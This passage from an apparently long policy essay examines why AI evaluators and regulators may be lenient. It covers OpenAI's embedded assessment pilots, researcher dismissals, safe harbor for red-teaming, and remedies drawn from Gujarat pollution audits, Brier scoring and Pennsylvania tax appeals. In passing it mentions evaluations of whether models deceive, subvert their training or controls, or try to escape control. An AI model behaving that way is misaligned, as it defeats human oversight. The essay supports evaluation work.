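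OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for assessments by four organisations. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own training or controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. The others are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

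OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also thinks the terms fall short of the promise.

A narrow scope can leave a danger undiscovered even if the evaluator reports everything it finds. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator restricted to the finished model could truthfully have reported finding no such problem. Apollo Research therefore insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its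 work at OpenAI, so readers will at least be able to learn which questions it could not investigate.

The pilots are also short. An evaluator that hopes for a second contract writes up its findings at about the time OpenAI decides whether to offer one. The electricity commissioners Leaver studied opened fewer reviews when their terms were shorter, and a six-week assessment is far shorter than any of those terms. Whether evaluators respond the same way is unknown.

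### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

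The two accounts may partly describe the same conduct, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator. Outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was justified without knowing what information was involved and what the researchers had permission to share. OpenAI still included METR among its assessors five weeks later. But any employee who followed the dispute now has a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. METR could lose information this way without being challenged itself, and might never learn what it had missed.

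### Legal protection and common standards

Researchers who test a public product without the developer's help may have to break its terms of use, for example to find out whether a chatbot will give dangerous instructions. The developer can then close their accounts or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows rules for disclosing flaws responsibly. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies.

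One objection to developers promising not to sue researchers is that criminals can claim to be researchers, and both may send requests that look identical. Independent vetting would help, but it would also exclude people without the right connections, who sometimes find the worst flaws. A developer's promise also can't bind prosecutors or other companies. And it would do little for METR's work at Anthropic, because METR needs continued cooperation, which a promise not to sue doesn't guarantee.

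Common standards could make it more obvious when an evaluator has seen too little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor who could claim only "level 1" would find it harder to imply that a brief audit was conclusive.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing is premature. She thinks developers' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape control. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. That would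 also make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator.

The redactions in METR's November assessment show how difficult this will be for the most sensitive questions. Disclosure rules might also encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to Pulse Augur's summary of another METR note. A lawyer who would otherwise advise against publishing a bad result might advise against running the test.

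### Missing records

No public data show whether evaluators of AI systems reach more lenient conclusions when they depend on the developer. To find out, a researcher could compare evaluators' first drafts with their published reports, or have dependent and independent evaluators judge the same system with the same access. Nobody seems to have made either comparison. The New York studies also can't show how many audits employers commissioned and kept private.

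There also appears to be no public count of the evaluations that developers refused, or of the evaluators they stopped working with. Confidentiality rules would make one hard to compile. METR (2026) applies its own confidentiality levels to its relationships with AI companies as well as to their unreleased models. Its report on the early 2026 pilot shows that four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth had withdrawn.

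## Institutional designs that reduce the skew

Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill might be stricter if someone else chose and paid them. This is probably the best-tested remedy for a skew. Economists tested it on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but nobody seems to have tested it with AI systems.

### Auditors the client can't choose

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's pollution on three visits and reports to the plant and the state pollution board. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping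 some of them.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the pollution board, on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings ("back-checks"). In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which was still far more than the usual price.

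Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

| Particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
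| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

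About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution measurements at the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 per cent of cases when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent when the excess was less than half the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

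The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Roughly 30 per cent of plants filed no audit report under either system, so the reform did nothing about plants that avoided the audit altogether, as many New York employers may be doing. Two years may also be too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

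The reform addressed auditors' dependence on their clients, not fear of lawsuits. In the threshold formula, it reduced the part of R that comes from lost business. A regulator's salary doesn't come from the companies it judges, so central payment would not help an official who fears being sued.

AI developers could pay into a fund that a public body uses to assign evaluators and to have a second team repeat a random sample of their tests. The evaluators would need a legal right of access, since otherwise a developer could still punish them by withholding information. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where such learning is expensive, but longer assignments also give evaluators more time to become friends with the developer's staff. Whoever runs the fund would become the evaluators'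 new client, and a government that wants its national AI company to succeed might prefer lenient evaluators.

Back-checks are easiest when a second team can repeat the original measurement. The team can count how often a model gives dangerous instructions, but it can't measure the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe.

### Estimating the risk before deciding what to do

Gujarat's auditors only reported the pollution, and the board decided on the penalties. Elsewhere the same officials often do both jobs, and can adjust a risk estimate until it supports the decision they find easiest to defend. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) recommended that American agencies clearly distinguish assessing a risk from deciding how to manage it. The council also wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before each decision, have outside scientists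 review it, and follow uniform guidelines, according to its *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993). It did not want a separate central body to take over the assessments.

The official in the earlier example privately puts a risk at 15 per cent when the rules require restriction above 10. If a colleague has already published an estimate of 15 per cent, the official can't quietly write 8. The official can still be lenient, but only by openly overruling the estimate or the rule, and outsiders can see which one was overruled. The Pentagon gave up this safeguard in the Anthropic case by letting the official who was negotiating with the company assess the risk.

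Uniform guidelines help because officials write them before they know which company will gain or lose. An assessor who follows a standard assumption is also harder to accuse of bias than one who chooses an assumption for each case. But a standard assumption can be wrong in a particular case, as the EPA admitted about chloroform.

If a risk estimate above 10 per cent automatically leads to restriction, a developer will fight an estimate of 11 per cent as hard as it would have fought the restriction itself. Assessors would then face the pressure that used to fall on the decision-maker. Assessors can also hide a policy choice among their assumptions, as Wagner warned in the case of toxic chemicals. Publishing the estimate under each plausible assumption would make that harder. Nobody seems to have measured whether agencies produce less skewed estimates when they separate estimating risk from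 deciding whether to restrict.

In the EU, technical staff in the AI Office could publish what they think a model can do before other officials decide whether to designate it. They would have to leave out details that could help someone misuse the model. If the Commission then gave way to a tariff threat, it would have to contradict its own staff's published finding.

### Scoring the estimates

Once assessors state probabilities, others can check how accurate those probabilities are. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

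Suppose an official believes that a system has a 0.15 chance of causing a serious incident within a year. Reporting 0.15 gives an expected loss of

0.15 × (1 − 0.15)² + 0.85 × (0 − 0.15)² = 0.1275.

Reporting 0.05, to avoid a fight with the developer, gives

0.15 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.85 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.1375.

An official who believes q and reports r expects a loss of

q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The first term does not depend on the official's report, and the second is zero only when r equals q, so reporting honestly gives the best expected score.

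However, Brier scores barely penalize small lies. If the rules require restriction above 0.10, an official who believes the risk is 0.15 can report 0.10 and clear the system, which adds only 0.0025 to the official's expected loss. In the earlier example with R = 12 and C = 2, clearing saves the official 10 units of personal trouble. To offset that, the penalty for a full point of Brier loss would have to be 4,000 units. Scores are more useful for detecting a skew across many judgments than for preventing one dishonest report.

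There will never be enough judgments to score officials' forecasts of disasters reliably. Suppose each new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and one official always reports 0.1 per cent. After 20 models, there is an 82 per cent chance that nothing has happened, in which case the official has a better score than a colleague who honestly reported 1 per cent every time. It would take about 2,000 models before the expected gap between their scores was twice its standard error. Even detecting an official who says 5 per cent when the true chance is 15 per cent would take about 200 judgments by the same test. If officials restrict a model, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm without the restriction, so that forecast cannot be scored.

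An agency could instead score forecasts of smaller, nearer-term events. Before a release, an assessor could state the probability that outside testers will defeat a safeguard within 30 days, that a second laboratory will reproduce a test result, or that the developer will report a serious incident within a year. Ten such questions about each of 40 models would produce 400 outcomes, although these would provide less information than 400 independent outcomes because results for the same model tend to be correlated. A panel with more time and better access could also reassess a random sample of models, and the agency could score the original estimates against the panel's, although this would not detect any skew that the panel shared with the original assessors.

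Assessors would probably put more effort into the questions that count towards their score, and someone who predicts broken safeguards well may still be poor at judging catastrophic risks. Publishing the forecasts could also bias them downwards. If an agency clears a model after publishing a 15 per cent risk and an accident follows, plaintiffs and journalists will cite that number, so an assessor may report a lower one to protect colleagues who want to clear the model. Publishing the scores immediately and the individual forecasts a few years later would reduce this pressure, but it would also keep the public uninformed for longer.

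### Letting someone contest a clearance

In Prendergast's model, officials become lenient because people who benefit from an error don't complain about it. An obvious remedy is to let someone else complain. In the earlier example of an AI model below the EU's computation threshold, R was 11, C was 2, and the official restricted the model only if its chance of being dangerous exceeded 19 per cent. Suppose a public body could contest clearances, did so 30 per cent of the time and won 20 per cent of those cases. With the same costs as before for defending and losing a case, C would rise by 0.3 × (10 + 0.2 × 40), or 5.4, and the decision threshold would fall to about 14 per cent, closer to the example's ideal of 10 per cent.

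Two-way review can also overcorrect. If rival developers contested 90 per cent of clearances and won 30 per cent of those cases, C would rise by 19.8. The threshold would then drop just below zero, and the official would restrict everything.

Pennsylvania has had two-way review of property assessments for years. Owners can appeal against valuations that are too high, and school districts and other taxing bodies can appeal against those that are too low, which lets them correct an assessor's leniency. The districts have used this right selectively. Upper Merion, near Philadelphia, appealed only against commercial properties, although more than 80 per cent of its homes had assessment ratios below the county's usual level. The district had its own reasons to be lenient towards homeowners. *Local tax assessment appeals and what you need to know* (Lerner, 2017) explains that commercial appeals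 brought in more money, and that the district also wanted to avoid upsetting homeowners, who vote.

Owners of apartment buildings sued the school district. The lower courts dismissed the case because the law gave the district a clear right to appeal, according to Justia's *Valley Forge Towers v. Upper Merion SD* (2017). Pennsylvania's Supreme Court revived it, holding that the state constitution requires uniform taxes, so a district can't choose its targets by type of property.

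Districts may still choose their targets by the money at stake. In May 2026 the same court upheld the Downingtown district's policy of appealing only when a higher valuation could bring in at least $10,000 a year in extra tax. The vote was 4 to 3, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Pennsylvania Justices Bless School District’s Tax Appeal Method* (2026). In *Downingtown Area School District v. Chester County Board of Assessment Appeals*, Mundy (2026) wrote for the majority that a district can't afford to appeal every low valuation, and that correcting the costliest ones makes taxes fairer for everyone else. Over 100 of the district's 28,000 properties qualified, and its consultant picked fifteen. The district then added an apartment complex that had just sold for $82 million. Raising the complex's assessment to the county's usual ratio would bring in about $240,000 a year.

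A money threshold selects the most expensive errors, which may not be the worst ones. At that apartment complex's tax rate, assessing a $20 million building 5 per cent too low costs the taxing bodies about $15,600 a year, while assessing a $200,000 house 40 per cent too low costs them about $1,250. The district would consider appealing against the first valuation and ignore the second, though the percentage error on the house was eight times as large.

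Ease of proof matters too. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, school districts look for recently sold properties because the sale price is strong evidence of value. Kirk and Morella (2022) report that people call this the "newcomer tax". Two identical neighboring houses can have different tax bills because one was sold. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court split evenly in 2023 on a policy that considered only recent sales, and Mundy left the question open.

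Fear of the other side's lawyers can also deter a challenger. Downingtown's consultant advised against appealing the assessment of a Lowe's hardware store, partly because the store's lawyer was known for arguing that large shops should be valued as if they were empty, and that argument could have lowered the assessment. The consultant also said that the store was on his list only because of a typing error. Mundy thought it perfectly proper for a district to avoid an appeal that might lose money. Avoiding such appeals makes sense for the district's budget, but it means that an aggressive lawyer can protect a low valuation from both the assessor and the challenger.

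These court cases don't show whether Pennsylvania's assessors value property more accurately because districts can appeal. Patent examiners responded weakly to the challenges that Congress introduced in 2012, which suggests that a right to contest clearances has little effect if the official never hears the result.

In the EU, the scientific panel would have more influence if the Commission had to answer its alerts in writing by a fixed date. A public body with access to the confidential files could also contest clearances, choosing at least some of them by lot so that neither money nor fear determined which ones it examined. It should pay the developer's costs when it loses. Dougherty (2026), dissenting in the Downingtown case, objected that only the owners a district singles out have to pay for a defence. A developer whose clearance was sound could make the same complaint.

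### Deferring on the science but not the motive

Judges can look for improper motives without redoing a technical judgment. In March 2026 a Pennsylvania appeals court ruled against Upper Merion again, in a case over the King of Prussia Mall. Fizzano Cannon (2026), in *Upper Merion Area School District v. King of Prussia Associates*, noted that the district had filed 82 appeals, none of them against a single-family home, although some homes met its financial criteria. Its business administrator had repeatedly told the school board and the public that the district aimed to pursue commercial and industrial property. The courts could reject the appeals on this evidence without deciding what the mall was worth.

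A court could accept an AI regulator's reading of a capability test unless that reading was clearly unreasonable, but check closely whether the regulator had followed its own procedures, treated similar companies alike and given its real reasons. Officials would then have less to fear from a lawsuit over an honest technical judgment. Seven County strengthened this kind of deference for environmental reviews. But deference also protects careless work, so it makes most sense where someone else checks the science.

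Officials may respond by hiding their motives. Upper Merion and Downingtown had nearly identical policies, both numbered 605.1. Like Upper Merion, Downingtown appealed no single-family home valuations in the year at issue. But Downingtown had challenged residential valuations in other years, and nobody there had announced a plan to spare homeowners. Because of that second difference, a lawyer advising a third district would tell its officials to say less in meetings.

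Record-keeping rules can limit this. Upper Merion failed to preserve emails about its policy, board papers and a "watch list" of properties, even though the mall's owner had formally asked it to. The trial court allowed the judge to assume that the missing documents would have helped the mall. A regulator that faced the same penalty would have less to gain from losing its files.

A court that examines regulators' motives will catch hostility more often than timidity. An official who wants to punish a company may say so in public, but one who clears a model out of fear will probably write that the evidence was insufficient. To detect that fear, a court would need other evidence, such as a regulator restricting a small company's model but not a larger company's model with similar test results. The court would also need to work faster, because any AI model would be obsolete by the end of a case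 like Upper Merion's, which filed its appeals over the mall in 2012 and was still in court 14 years later.

### Terms, deadlines and immunity

A government can also make officials less vulnerable to challenges without changing the challenges themselves. The best evidence for this is Leaver's finding that electricity commissioners with longer terms opened more reviews. The head of an AI regulator could risk making more enemies if the job came with a single long term and politicians could end it early only for misconduct. But a bad appointee would stay longer, and companies would have more time to win the official over. Expertise in AI also goes out of date quickly. Someone who began a six-year term in early 2022 took office before ChatGPT existed. A long term for the head and shorter ones for technical advisers might be a reasonable compromise, though the advisers would then be more vulnerable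 to challenges.

Deadlines prevent officials from avoiding a challenge by never deciding. In the United States, people harmed by an agency's delay can sue to make it act, but the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that courts will dismiss the suit if Congress left the action to the agency's discretion instead of requiring it. A mandatory deadline therefore lets people challenge inaction, which raises C when inaction leaves a product on the market.

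Fixed deadlines may lead officials to rush. The link between the FDA's legal deadlines and unsafe drugs is disputed, but there is related evidence from dates not set by law. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. About 20 per cent of approvals come in the December surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Cohen and colleagues think regulators hurry to meet internal targets. Another possible explanation is that harder applications pile up towards the end of the year, but the pattern is still a reason to be careful with any fixed date.

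What happens when the deadline passes also matters. A nervous official can clear a model by doing nothing if silence counts as clearance, while treating silence as restriction makes the developer bear the consequences of the agency's slowness. Allowing one extension, with a published reason, would avoid both extremes. The review period should start only when the developer has supplied everything the agency needs, so that a developer can't deliver thousands of pages in the last week.

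Immunity from lawsuits reduces R and C by different amounts, so it can create a skew as well as remove one. Suppose R is 12, mostly from lawsuits by developers, and C is 8, mostly from the press and the legislature. With L = 10 and H = 90, the decision threshold is 0.14. If immunity cuts R to 4 and doesn't change C, the threshold falls to 0.06, and an official who was slightly too lenient becomes too strict. The 1995 limits on financial auditors' liability had the opposite effect, because they mainly reduced C. Immunity also protects officials who didn't read the evidence, so it usually makes sense to keep them liable for bad faith.

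For many regulators, personal liability is a small part of the problem. An American official whose decision is overturned normally pays nothing, because the company sues the agency. Italian officials can owe the state money for costly mistakes. In 2020, to discourage them from putting off decisions, Italy limited this liability to intentional wrongdoing when an official's action caused the harm, but kept officials liable for gross negligence when they failed to act. Clearing an AI model and restricting it are both actions, so a similar rule in AI regulation would put pressure only on officials who refused to decide.
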